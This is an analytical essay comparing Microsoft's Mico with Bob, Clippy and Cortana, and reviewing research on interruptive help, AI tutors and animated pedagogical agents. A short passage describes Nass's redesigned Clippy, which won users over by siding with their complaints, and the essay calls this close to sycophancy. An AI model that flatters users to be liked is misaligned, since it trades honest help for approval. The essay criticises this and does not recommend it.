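GeekWire compared Mico with the retired characters Bob, Clippy and Cortana. "Microsoft has been here before, repeatedly," the site wrote. That description of Microsoft's habits is hard to dispute, but whether Mico failed in the same way as the earlier characters depends on what went wrong with them.

### Microsoft Bob

Microsoft Bob, released in March 1995, covered Windows with a cartoon house. Users opened programs by clicking objects in its rooms, such as a wall calendar for appointments or a checkbook for household finances. A yellow dog named Rover guided them. Rover was part of the interface and stayed on screen the whole time, rather than appearing in response to a particular event.

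Bob addressed a real problem, the difficulty of learning to use a computer. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office in the 1990s, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy* that people who bought a computer often signed up for evening classes lasting several weeks.

The design drew on the work of two Stanford researchers, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who claimed that people apply social rules to computers, understanding and treating them as if they were people (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, *Intelligent Failures*, 2019). On this view, someone who knows that a program has no feelings may still resent it for being rude, and a friendly guide could make a confusing machine less intimidating. Karen Fries, who co-led Bob's development, wrote a 1994 paper with both researchers.

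Adults found Bob belittling, and the messiness of Windows showed through its cartoon interface, according to *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a post on SIGCIS's site for historians of computing. Axios reported that Microsoft discontinued Bob after a year of mockery. Sinofsky's team concluded that Office could not put all its functions inside a cartoon world, but did not conclude that the character was a mistake.

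### What Clippy did

Customers kept writing to Microsoft to ask for features that Office already had. Office workers who got stuck usually went to a nearby colleague who had mastered the software, and Microsoft set out to build that kind of help into the product. The result was the Office Assistant, released with Office 97. Its default character was Clippit, soon known as Clippy, a paper clip with eyes and expressive eyebrows. Users could replace it with a dog, a cat, a cartoon Einstein or several others.

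The Assistant answered questions typed in ordinary language. For example, "how to print sideways" led to the setting for landscape pages. It also guessed what people needed from their recent actions. *More about learning from the past*, a Microsoft blog post that Sinofsky wrote before Office 2007, gives the example of someone who clicks Print, cancels and clicks Print again. If that person then clicked on the character, it would suggest help with printing.

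Microsoft also had Clippy deliver Office's routine messages, such as asking whether to save a file. That made it hard to ignore, since even people who never wanted help saw it while they worked.

Reviewers disliked the Assistant almost from the start. Salon (1997) quoted one critic who compared the "sappy, winking, grinning, boinking thing" to a slap in the face, though the article also said the Assistant gave decent help if users phrased their questions properly. But Sinofsky recalls frequent praise in early testing, and Microsoft was still receiving fan letters about "the little guy" years later. Technically skilled testers tended to want to turn it off immediately, or to say that it wasn't for them but might suit other people.

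### Lumière, and what Office 97 kept

Some of the technology behind the Assistant came from Lumière, a Microsoft Research project that began in 1993 under Eric Horvitz. The project aimed to use a person's on-screen actions to estimate what they were trying to do and whether they wanted help.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers first tested whether human experts could work out what a user was trying to do. They gave volunteers tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel and told them that an experimental help system would sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who were watching a copy of the volunteer's screen. The experts could often identify the volunteer's goal, but they were typically unsure. Bad advice misled volunteers, who took it seriously and began experimenting with whatever feature it mentioned.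 The experts saw this, thought they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice. With practice they became more cautious and started their suggestions with "if you are trying to do x".

The team also learned from the study which behavior to look for. Someone who needs help may open one menu after another, undo what they just did, or suddenly stop after a burst of activity. None of these signs is reliable alone. A person may also stop to answer the phone, for example. Lumière therefore combined the signs in a Bayesian network, a model that records how likely each sign is when someone needs help and when they don't, and uses this to calculate the probability that a person showing those signs needs help.

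In the Excel prototype, a small window with advice appeared only when that probability passed a threshold, which users could adjust with a control in the window. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed, and the system did not offer help again until its best guess about the problem changed.

Office 97 left out most of this. The Assistant covered far more topics than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but it kept no lasting profile of the user and considered only a few recent actions. Most importantly, Horvitz and colleagues write that Office did not use the part that offered help based on how likely the user was to need it. The Assistant showed its guesses only when the user asked.

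The notorious letter prompt therefore probably did not use Lumière's estimates. Sinofsky describes a much simpler trigger. When a user started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, Clippy remarked that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help.

Sinofsky and Horvitz have disagreed about the lesson of Clippy. Sinofsky writes that the artificial intelligence of the time was inadequate for deciding when to step in. He was hurt when Horvitz, the researcher behind the Bayesian work, told *The Economist* that Office had used too little of it. The 1998 paper supports Horvitz on what Office left out, but it doesn't show that the full system would have succeeded, because it reports no trial of the prototype's prompts with ordinary users.

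### The letter prompt as a decision

Someone who types "Dear" is very likely writing a letter, but that is little reason to think they want help with it. Whether to interrupt them depends on how likely they are to want help, how useful the help would be and how disruptive an unwanted interruption would be.

Suppose, for illustration, that Clippy's letter prompt saves 60 seconds for someone who wants help and wastes 10 seconds for someone who doesn't. If 100 people type "Dear" and 10 of them want help, the prompt saves those 10 people a total of 600 seconds and wastes 900 seconds for the other 90. Together, the users lose 300 seconds, even though each person helped gains six times as much time as each person interrupted loses.

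More generally, let p be the probability that the user wants help, B the benefit of helping and C the harm of a needless interruption. The prompt is worth showing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (B + C). Here the threshold is 10 / 70, or about 14%, so the prompt isn't worth showing when only 10% of the letter writers want help.

Lumière looked for better evidence before interrupting. Suppose that 60% of the people who want help search through several menus and then pause, and that 10% of the others do the same. Of the 100 letter writers, 6 who want help and 9 who don't would show this pattern. Someone who shows it therefore has a 6 in 15, or 40%, chance of wanting help, which is well above the threshold. Prompting only those 15 people saves 360 seconds and loses 90, for a net gain of 270 seconds. The other four people who want help don't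 get a prompt, but they can still ask for help.

The real letter prompt was probably less worthwhile than the one in this example. Sinofsky admits that accepting the offer opened an "incredibly complicated" series of choices, most of which people did not use, so the prompt helped less than it could have. An unwanted prompt also probably wasted more time than a glance at the screen, given how much bad advice distracted Lumière's volunteers. If a useful prompt saves 20 seconds and an unwanted one wastes 30, the threshold rises to 60%.

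Repeating the offer made the problem worse. After someone has turned it down five times, the chance that they want help the sixth time may be only 1%. With the original figures, the sixth prompt would on average save the user 0.6 seconds and waste 9.9. Remembering a refusal would have required little or no artificial intelligence.

A less intrusive offer of help can be worth making even when the user is less likely to need it. SIGCIS contrasts Clippy with the red line that word processors draw under a misspelled word, which people can deal with when they like. If noticing the line takes half a second and a correction is worth 60 seconds, the line is worth drawing even when the chance of a mistake is only 1%.

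### Why people disliked it

Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, examined the reaction to Clippy in his 2003 honors thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, which combined theory with qualitative and quantitative studies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen agents to find out whether Clippy was a bad idea or a good idea done badly, and he concluded that it was both.

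Swartz named the letter prompt as Clippy's main fault. He argued that an assistant should leave users feeling in control and follow human rules of etiquette, and that Clippy did neither. His studies found that people's view of an agent depended on how they or the software labeled it, whether it looked like a character, and whether it behaved politely or told jokes. Some users found Clippy helpful, or at least entertaining.

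In a passage that Nova (2009) quotes in *About why people hate Clippy*, Swartz reports that the interviews also showed that beginners, whom Microsoft most wanted to help, were unsure what the Assistant was for. More experienced users thought it was responsible for things that other parts of Word did, such as automatic formatting. Users can evidently blame a visible character for the whole program in a way they wouldn't blame a help menu.

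Swartz also offered an explanation for the good early tests, arguing that annoyances may not show up if "one merely tests an interface once" (quoted in Torres, 2017, *Clippy, the underappreciated icon we never knew we'd miss*). A character's charm may wear off by the third meeting. SIGCIS makes a similar point, citing a Microsoft engineer who said the Assistant was optimized for first-time use.

The interviews are better evidence of people's opinions than of what caused them, because hating Clippy was a popular joke by 2003 and some people may have repeated it instead of examining their own experience. But the complaint about the letter prompt also fits the Lumière study, which took place before anyone had heard of Clippy.

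Nass reached much the same diagnosis. Microsoft asked him in 1998 for evidence that Clippy could be improved. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, he asks readers to judge Clippy as they would a person. Clippy repeated offers that users had refused, gave the same unhelpful answer when they rephrased a question, and never learned their names or preferences.

Nass then tried a version of Clippy that gave the same help but had better social tactics. After each answer, Clippy asked whether it had been useful. If the user clicked "no", Clippy said it was angry, opened an email of complaint to Microsoft and urged the user to make the complaint tougher. Nass showed this version to 25 people and reports that all of them loved it.

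That is weak evidence that the new Clippy was a better assistant. Nass describes no comparison group or repeated use, so the novelty may have worn off as it had with the original. The new Clippy was also no better at helping. People liked it because it took their side against Microsoft, which is close to sycophancy.

Clippy's failure doesn't contradict Nass and Reeves's claim that people will react socially, since people did respond to the paper clip as they would to a rude acquaintance. But a social reaction isn't necessarily a favorable one, and Microsoft seems to have counted on people being pleased. A character that gives a useless answer can seem dense or indifferent, while a plain help window that gives the same answer is only unhelpful.

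In *Polite computing*, Whitworth (2005) proposed that polite software respects users' choices, discloses itself, offers useful choices and remembers past ones. The paper used Clippy as an example of software that people disable because it is impolite. Alberts (2023), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, found that people disliked interfaces whose wording or behavior was pushy, "mothering", guilt-tripping or passive-aggressive.

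Better artificial intelligence does not remove the problem. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested PEARL, an assistant for game players that looks up relevant material before it answers. Four of the ten participants complained that it interrupted them with advice they had not asked for. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the explanations they had requested. The study was small, but the complaint is nearly the same as the one Word users made in 1997.

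### How Microsoft retired Clippy

Microsoft withdrew Clippy in stages. In April 2001 it announced that Office XP, which went on sale on May 31, would have the character off by default, though users could turn it back on. It removed the Assistant entirely in Office 2007.

The official reason, given by product manager Lisa Gurry, was that Office XP was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful" (Microsoft, 2001). The marketing was more open about users' dislike of Clippy. WNYC Studios' *Mr. Clippy* (2001) quoted angry comments from a website that Microsoft sponsored, including one from a woman who wanted to know whether she could turn the paper clip off. InternetNews' *Microsoft Promoting Office XP's Usability With Web Campaign* reported that Clippy's absence had become a selling point because the character had a habit of appearing unasked at bad moments.

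A photograph in Newcomb (2019), *Microsoft Revived and Killed Clippy*, shows Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos saying goodbye to Clippy on stage at the launch. In *Clippy*, Sinofsky and Chen (2019) recall a retirement party in San Francisco with its own blues song. People who liked the character could keep using it for several more years.

### Cortana

Cortana was a voice assistant that answered spoken or typed requests. Microsoft named it after an artificial intelligence in the Halo video games and hired the actress who voiced that character. Microsoft released it on Windows Phone in 2014 and on Windows 10 in 2015.

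Cortana had a name and a voice but much less of a visible character than Bob or Clippy. Baym and colleagues group it with Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri as "feminine yet disembodied" assistants. They found Clippy's clumsiness more endearing, in retrospect, than the smoothness of its successors.

Microsoft retired the standalone Cortana app in 2023 to make way for Copilot. GeekWire mentions no user revolt like the one against Clippy, so Cortana's end looks more like a replacement by a newer assistant than a rejection of the character. It is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft's characters all fail for the same reason.

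### How Mico compares

Clippy is the best test of the press's comparison, because people's reasons for disliking it are so well documented.

| | Clippy | Mico in Copilot Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clicks and questions, but also cues such as typing "Dear" | The user started a voice conversation, and Mico reacted to it |
| Switching off | Possible from Office 97 onward, though some users didn't know how | Possible from launch, with the voice conversation continuing |
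| Competence of the system | Matched questions and recent actions to a library of help topics | A large language model that could discuss almost anything |
| Ending | Off by default in 2001, removed in Office 2007 | Removed from voice conversations from August 2026, kept in Learn Live |

The most important difference between Clippy and Mico is what made them appear. Clippy's characteristic mistake was offering help to people who were busy with something else. Mico appeared in Copilot Voice after a person had already decided to talk to an assistant, so its smile could be distracting but did not interrupt work on a letter or a spreadsheet. The text-only Mico in GroupMe is closer to Clippy in this respect, because it joins group chats unprompted.

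Sinofsky writes that Office 97 already had settings for turning the Assistant off, so Clippy and Mico differed less in this respect than some coverage implied. An Associated Press article that The Star ran as *Microsoft hopes Mico succeeds where Clippy failed* (2025), for example, called Mico "easy to shut off", in contrast to Clippy. Mico's advantage was that people could remove the face without losing anything else.

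Copilot is also far more capable than the Office Assistant was, but that is little evidence of Mico's own merits. Office gave help through Clippy, so bad help made the character look stupid, whereas Mico only accompanied answers that Copilot would have given anyway. Users could still have blamed Mico for Copilot's mistakes, as they blamed Clippy for Word's automatic formatting, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

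Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Associated Press in 2025 that Clippy had not been "well-attuned to user needs at the time" and that people were now much more ready for an assistant like it. He expected technically skilled users to prefer an assistant that behaves like a machine, while people who trust machines less would do better with one that is a little more human.

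Reimer's first point is sound. His prediction about less trusting users is plausible, but it resembles what Microsoft believed in 1997, when skilled testers told the Office team that the Assistant might suit other people. The beginners Swartz interviewed were confused by the Assistant.

Andreou promoted Mico by saying Microsoft had designed it to be "genuinely useful", without flattering people or trying to keep them talking. These sensible aims addressed people's worries about chatbots in 2025. Clippy's users had not complained that it flattered them or was too absorbing, and avoiding those faults would not by itself have made people want an animated face.

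Microsoft wrote in 2001 that Clippy had been "demoted", and Engadget used the same word for Mico 25 years later. Both times, Microsoft presented the loss of a character as progress in the product. It openly used complaints about Clippy to sell Office XP, but it cited no complaints about Mico in 2026 and gave people who liked the character in voice conversations no way to turn it back on.

The claim that Mico repeated Clippy's failure is therefore mostly wrong about the cause. Like Clippy, Mico may have become less charming with repeated use, but testing that would require data on whether people left the character on after the first few weeks. Mico is closer to Bob in that both were friendly layers over software that worked without them. But Copilot's users never had to go through Mico, whereas Bob made people go through a cartoon house to reach their programs.

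## Learn Live, and whether an animated tutor helps people learn

Mico now has a narrower job than Bob or Clippy had. It helps teach people who have asked for a lesson, which avoids the problem of unwanted help but doesn't show that Mico helps anyone learn. Learn Live could be a good tutor because it asks good questions, even without a face on the screen. Researchers have mostly studied question-led AI tutors and animated characters in separate experiments.

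### A Learn Live session

Microsoft's *Copilot for college students* (2025) describes Learn Live as a "voice-based study mode" that proceeds "one question at a time". Going by that description and the launch post, a session runs roughly like this:

1. The learner opens Learn Live and says what they want to study. Microsoft suggests preparing for finals, practicing a language or exploring a new subject.
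2. Copilot asks a question about the topic instead of simply giving the answer.
3. The learner replies aloud, and Copilot uses further questions to guide them toward the idea.
4. Along the way, Copilot shows visual cues and uses an interactive whiteboard.
5. Mico acts as the tutor, with what Microsoft calls "real-time animation and voice".

In the early build that TestingCatalog saw, Mico appeared in the lower left corner, beside a board with the prompt "what would you like to learn?"

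Mico was an optional face for Copilot's voice in Copilot Voice, but Microsoft presents the character as the tutor in Learn Live. InfoQ (2025) described it that way within weeks of the launch. Learners will therefore probably hear the voice as Mico's, and may credit Mico with a good question that the language model generated.

Microsoft says little about how the parts work together. It doesn't explain whether learners can draw on the whiteboard, whether Mico's movements relate to what is on it, or whether they can switch the character off during a lesson if they find it distracting.

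### An invented example

The following exchange is invented, but it fits Microsoft's description. A student wants to practice adding fractions. Copilot asks her to add one half and one third, and she says two fifths, having added the tops and then the bottoms. Instead of correcting her, Copilot asks whether two fifths is more or less than a half. She says it's less. Copilot asks how she could start with a half, add something and end up with less, and she says she couldn't. The whiteboard then shows a bar cut into six equal parts, and Copilot asks how many of them make a half. She says three make a half and two make a third, so the answer is five sixths.

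When the bar appears, Mico could help the student know where to look by pointing to three of the six parts while the voice says "a half". It could also distract her, for example by bouncing while she counts.

Mico's facial expressions are harder to get right. A smile at the correct answer, "five sixths", does no harm. But if Mico looks puzzled as soon as the student says "two fifths", she knows the answer is wrong before she has compared the two numbers, and Copilot's question no longer serves its purpose. A student could get into the habit of guessing until Mico smiles. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s, got its answers in much the same way, by tapping its hoof until the questioner's posture changed.

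The opposite mistake is possible too. If Mico responds to a cheerful tone of voice, it might nod at a confident wrong answer.

### Three study tools with similar names

Microsoft has offered at least three study tools under the Copilot name, and their names are easy to mix up.

| | Learn Live | Study and Learn mode, or Study Mode | Study and Learn Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people use it | By speaking | By typing | By typing |
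| Where it started | Consumer Copilot | Consumer Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot, for schools and colleges |
| What it offers | Questions, visual cues, a whiteboard | Guided study sessions and quizzes | Questions, writing advice, flashcards, quizzes and other exercises |
| Mico | Yes, as the tutor | Not needed | Not mentioned by Microsoft |

The typed mode reached Copilot in October 2025, after ChatGPT and Gemini had introduced their own learning modes, according to Rocky's (2025) *Copilot now has a learning mode too! “Study and Learn” officially debuts*. Early reports blurred the difference between this mode and Learn Live. TestingCatalog, for example, described the yellow Mico as part of a voice experience within "Study and Learn mode". Microsoft lists Study Mode, Mico and Learn Live as separate features. It says students need a school email address and an education account to use Study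 Mode, which suggests that Study Mode is the one intended for schools.

That tool, the Study and Learn Agent, is the one Microsoft has developed most visibly. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros New AI-Powered Teaching and Learning Tools* (2025) reported that a preview would start in November 2025, and Microsoft expected worldwide availability by May 13, 2026. According to Microsoft's *Study and Learn Agent overview*, students aged 13 and over can use it at no extra cost if their school has an education license and has enabled Copilot Chat for them. It runs on the web and on Windows, in English and 40 other languages, and can build exercises from a student's slides and documents. Microsoft's *How the Study and Learn Agent supports learning* lists "questions that prompt thinking before helping" among the agent's methods. The quizzes are ungraded. According to Microsoft's *Use the Study and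 Learn Agent*, fill-in-the-blank exercises make students recall an answer instead of recognizing it in a list.

Erik Ofgang, who teaches writing to college students, tried the agent for Tech & Learning's *Copilot Study and Learn Gets High Marks*. It did not write his essay, even when he asked for it as an "example", which had worked on ChatGPT's study mode.

Copilot was less impressive at interpreting what Ofgang said. When asked what he knew about atoms, he mentioned electrons and "protons, which consist of quarks and something else". Copilot praised his thinking but didn't ask what he meant by "something else", as a human tutor could have. It took the phrase as a hint at another particle in the nucleus, presumably the neutron. He seems to have meant something else inside the proton, which would be gluons, the particles that hold quarks together.

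At least a quarter of the links Copilot gave the reviewer didn't work. His broader complaint was that such tools bored him more the longer he used them, and he learned about particles faster from YouTube. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a character like Mico could help keep students interested, since they may stop answering even excellent questions if the tutor is dull.

### Is Learn Live still available?

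Learn Live with Mico is probably still available in the merged Copilot app to people with personal accounts, at least in the United States, but Microsoft's public statements don't settle the matter.

The best evidence is Microsoft's support page on retired features, where the company still said in late August 2026 that Mico "continues in Learn Live". Microsoft also didn't list Learn Live among the features it was retiring in the merger. However, it warned that some features might be temporarily unavailable during the rollout, without saying which.

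By November 20, the page where Microsoft markets Copilot to individuals mentioned neither Learn Live nor Mico. It promoted Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook under the slogan "Built for Work. Made for you." The omission suggests that Microsoft isn't trying hard to attract people to Learn Live, but it doesn't mean the company has withdrawn it, because a subscription page doesn't have to list every feature.

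Microsoft is just as unclear about who can use Learn Live. It launched the feature, like Mico, only in the United States, and its later support page names no countries or account types. Students who use Copilot through their school get the typed agent, and Microsoft's descriptions of that agent mention neither a spoken mode nor Mico. Mico's future may be in tutoring, but Microsoft has so far kept the character out of the version of Copilot it promotes to schools.

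### Does question-led tutoring work?

Socratic tutoring means teaching by asking a sequence of questions instead of stating the answer. It is attractive because the learner has to do the reasoning and the tutor finds out what the learner has misunderstood, as Copilot did with two fifths in the invented example.

It also has an obvious weakness, because questions can't draw out knowledge a person doesn't have. Someone who has never learned what a common denominator is may need to see a worked example before any question about one makes sense. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006) that beginners generally learn better from direct explanation. A good Socratic tutor therefore has to recognize when to explain instead of asking.

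The most useful experiment on whether an AI tutor should withhold answers took place at a high school in Turkey. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand math students over four 90-minute sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced it, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice:

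- Students in the control group used their textbooks and notes.
- Students with "GPT Base" could also use a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4.
- Students with "GPT Tutor" used the same model, but with instructions to give hints and not the full answer. Teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.

| | Grades during practice, compared with the control group | Grades on the exam, compared with the control group |
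|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

GPT Base was wrong about half the time, which today's models would not be on high school math. Many students also asked it for the answer, so they solved more practice problems but learned less from them. Better models don't remove this problem, because a chatbot that is always right would give students even less reason to work out the answer themselves.

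GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than classmates with a textbook, even though their practice grades had more than doubled. They also thought they had done better. Students' sense of having learned something is evidently a poor guide to whether they have, which is a reason for caution about studies of animated characters that rely on students' ratings.

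The students with GPT Tutor also couldn't switch to GPT Base when they got tired of hints, but someone using Learn Live at home can leave the lesson and ask ordinary Copilot for the answer. Microsoft evidently sees this problem in schools, where students can currently switch from the Study and Learn Agent to ordinary Copilot Chat if their school allows it. In November 2026, Microsoft announced in *Lock Copilot Chat to just Study and Learn Agent's tutoring mode* that schools would be able to prevent this, citing "strong customer demand".

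Other trials have had better results. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) tested a tutor built on GPT-4 with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. For one lesson, half the students worked at home with the AI tutor while the other half solved problems together in class. The groups swapped for a second lesson. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, and spent a median of 49 minutes with it, compared with 60 minutes in class.

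Those students were comparing a private tutor they could use at their own pace with a shared class, so the questions may not fully explain the result. The instructors had also planned each lesson and given the tutor worked solutions in advance. Learn Live is meant to help with whatever subject a person names, without solutions prepared by an instructor.

A randomized trial in Britain came closer to testing Socratic questions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports on 165 students at five secondary schools. Students who got stuck in math chatted by text with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a model that Google had trained for teaching. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and approved about 76% with at most a trivial edit. On problems from the next topic, students who had worked with LearnLM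 succeeded 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked with a human tutor alone. The supervising tutors especially praised LearnLM's Socratic questions.

The difference of 5.5 percentage points is encouraging, but the trial was small and the paper describes it as exploratory. The trial also tested an AI supervised by a human teacher, and Learn Live has no such supervision.

Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) covered a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This supports Microsoft's decision to make Learn Live withhold answers, though it doesn't establish that an hour with Learn Live is better than an hour with a good textbook. None of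 the three trials above depended on an animated character.

### Does a visible character add anything?

Researchers call an on-screen character that teaches a *pedagogical agent*, and they were already testing them when Clippy was new. The best-known early study is *The Persona Effect* (1997), by Lester and colleagues. They gave 100 middle school students a program called Design-A-Plant, in which students choose roots, stems and leaves that will survive in a given environment. Herman the Bug, an animated insect, flew around the screen and gave advice. The researchers made five versions of Herman, ranging from a fully expressive one to a mute one that gave no advice.

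Students liked every version of Herman, including the mute one. Lester and colleagues concluded that a lifelike character, even an inexpressive one, can improve how students see a lesson, and they named this the persona effect. Students also scored higher on tests after the lesson than before it.

But every student used Design-A-Plant with Herman, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the character and how much from designing plants. The study is good evidence that children enjoy an animated tutor, but weak evidence that they learn more from one.

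Moreno and colleagues (2001) made the missing comparison, again with Herman, in *The Case for Social Agency in Computer-Based Teaching*. In their first two experiments, some students heard him explain the lesson while others read the same words on the screen and saw no character. The students who heard Herman were more interested and did better at applying what they had learned to new problems, but they remembered no more of the lesson than the others.

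The students who learned with Herman the bug also heard a voice, so seeing him may not have been what helped them. In a later experiment, the researchers separated the two effects. Some students heard the words and others read them, and within each group some saw Herman and others didn't. Hearing the words improved students' scores, but seeing Herman made no difference. The researchers got the same result when they replaced him with a video of a human face.

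Microsoft faced a similar choice with Mico, since it could keep the voice and remove the face. Going by these experiments, a Learn Live student would do about as well on a test without Mico as with it, if the voice and whiteboard remained.

A study of AutoTutor, a program from the University of Memphis, reached a similar conclusion. AutoTutor taught computer literacy through conversation, asking students questions and giving hints when their answers were incomplete. *AutoTutor Improves Deep Learning of Computer Literacy: Is It the Dialog or the Talking Head?* (Graesser and colleagues, 2003) compared versions that delivered the tutor's words in print, as speech or through an animated head. The dialogue helped students learn, and the way the program delivered it made little difference.

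### How large the average effect is

Single experiments can mislead, so researchers have also averaged results across many studies in meta-analyses. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (Schroeder, Adesope and Gilbert, 2013) combined 43 studies with 3,088 participants and found an average benefit of g = 0.19 from including a character. *Effectiveness of Multimedia Pedagogical Agents Predicted by Diverse Theories* (Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) combined 32 comparisons with 2,104 participants and found an average benefit of g = 0.20.

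The effect size g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. If students without a character average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.2 means that students with the character average 72.

If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average learner with the character scores higher than about 58% of learners without it, compared with 50% if the character made no difference. If we pick one learner at random from each group, the one with the character has the higher score about 56% of the time. If the pass mark is 60, the share who fail falls from about 16% without the character to between 11% and 12% with it.

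An effect of that size would be welcome if it took no work to produce, but it is small compared with the effect of tutoring itself. *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2011) found that computer tutors which respond to each step of a student's work had an average effect of 0.76 relative to no tutoring, enough to move the average learner to about the 78th percentile. A company with limited time would do better to work on the tutor's questions than on its animated character.

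Even 0.2 may overstate how much the face helps. When a study compares a talking character with silent text, as Moreno's first two experiments did, the voice may account for some of the benefit.

The small size of the studies is another reason for caution. Those in the 2013 analysis had an average of about 72 participants, or 36 in each group if the researchers split them evenly. A study that small would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about one time in seven, because the measured effect would have to be more than twice that size to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the published studies will overstate the effect. With studies this small, it is also unsurprising that one finds a benefit and the next finds none.

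The effects also varied by learner and character. Schroeder and colleagues found larger benefits for schoolchildren than for college students, which would favor using Mico with younger learners. They also found that characters whose words appeared as text helped more than characters that spoke, the opposite of what Moreno's experiments suggest. But they were comparing studies that differed in many other ways, so I trust the experiments more on this point.

 

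Castro-Alonso and colleagues found a larger average effect for two-dimensional characters (0.38) than for three-dimensional ones (0.11). This suggests that a simple design like Mico's may suit a tutor better than a lifelike human, though a simple character isn't necessarily two-dimensional.

What the character does probably matters more than how it looks. *Getting the Point* (Li et al., 2019) compared on-screen tutors that pointed to the exact part of a diagram being discussed with tutors that gestured vaguely or not at all. Students learned more from the precise pointing, and eye tracking showed that they looked more at the relevant part of the screen. Unlike most smiles, this kind of pointing gives learners information that the voice alone doesn't. However, an arrow on the whiteboard might work just as well.

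### Characters driven by language models

Herman could only deliver prewritten lines. A character that runs on a language model can respond to whatever a student says, so the older experiments may underestimate what Mico could do.

Sonlu and colleagues (2024) tested such characters in *The Effects of Embodiment and Personality Expression on Learning in LLM-based Educational Agents*. Some versions of their tutor had only dialogue, some added an animated human, and some also expressed the tutor's personality through the human's face and body. Each version had either an outgoing, agreeable personality or a reserved, less agreeable one. Participants rated all the versions positively, including for learning, and found the outgoing personality more engaging. But these ratings may not reflect how much they learned, since the students who used GPT Tutor in Turkey also believed they had done better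 than they had.

*Ruffle&Riley* (2024), by Schmucker and colleagues, did measure learning. In their system, the learner explains a biology lesson to Ruffle, a student character, with help from Riley, a professor character. Across two online experiments with 200 people in total, users reported high engagement and found the support helpful. They took longer than people who only read the material, and there was no significant difference in short-term learning between the two groups. The experiments compared whole systems, so they can't isolate what the characters contributed.

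Both results resemble the persona effect of 1997 in that people enjoy the character, but a benefit for learning is hard to find. Enjoyment could still matter over a school year. If Mico kept a bored student practicing for ten more minutes a day, that student might learn more even if Mico didn't make the practice itself more effective. A single-session experiment can't detect that benefit, or whether students would tire of Mico, as users did of Clippy.

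### How far this supports Microsoft

The research gives some support to Microsoft's claim that Mico has more room to grow in tutoring. Animated tutors have a small but positive average effect on learning, and a character can do something useful in a lesson, especially when there is a diagram to point at. Mico could plausibly help if Microsoft connects the character's gestures to the whiteboard, but the experiments with Herman suggest that students would learn as much from the voice alone if Mico mainly smiles and nods.

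These studies compare lessons with and without a character. None of them measures whether the same character is more useful in a lesson than in an ordinary conversation with an assistant, which is also part of the claim.

No one appears to have published a study of Mico, and the trials of AI tutors tested other products. Microsoft could randomly assign students to use Learn Live with or without Mico, keep the voice, questions and whiteboard the same, and test them a week later on problems they hadn't seen. It would need about 400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

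## Whether a warm manner makes a better general assistant

Learn Live has one job, so a test on fractions can show whether it works. A general assistant is harder to assess, because the same person may ask it about recipes, tax forms and chest pains. Microsoft's case in 2025 for giving such an assistant a warm character comes down to four claims:

1. The leading assistants are becoming about equally capable.
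2. People will therefore choose between them by how they feel to use.
3. A warm character makes an assistant feel better to use.
4. An assistant can be warm without flattering people or making them dependent on it.

Microsoft made only the last two claims openly. It wrote in its launch post that Mico made voice conversations "feel more natural" and that Copilot was "empathetic and supportive, not sycophantic". It implied the first two claims. Suleyman argued in the same post that intelligence alone doesn't make an AI good, and Andreou told the Associated Press that he wanted a companion "that you can really feel".

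The first claim was doubtful for Copilot in particular, given its poor reputation for quality.

Suleyman had earlier co-founded Inflection, which promoted its chatbot Pi as "emotionally intelligent". According to Axios, Pi declined when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. Losing most of the staff behind it would have hurt any chatbot, so Pi's decline is little evidence about whether people wanted a warm one.

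### Personality without personhood

Two months before Mico's launch, Suleyman (2025) argued in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* that nobody should build AI companions that are not conscious but imitate consciousness so well that people believe it is real. He mainly feared that these believers would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He also worried about users who become attached to an AI or lose touch with reality. He wrote that there was no evidence that current models are conscious.

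Suleyman listed what such a system would need: fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims to have experiences, a sense of self, its own motivations, the ability to set goals, and autonomy. He thought developers could combine these within two or three years, but only if they chose to. He instead wanted "personality without personhood", meaning that an AI should always present itself as an AI and never claim to feel guilt or jealousy. He suggested that developers might also build in moments that remind users of its limits.

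Copilot already had the first three items on the list when Microsoft introduced Mico, and Microsoft's descriptions don't suggest that it claimed to suffer or to want anything. Mico was therefore compatible with the essay, at least if the essay is read literally.

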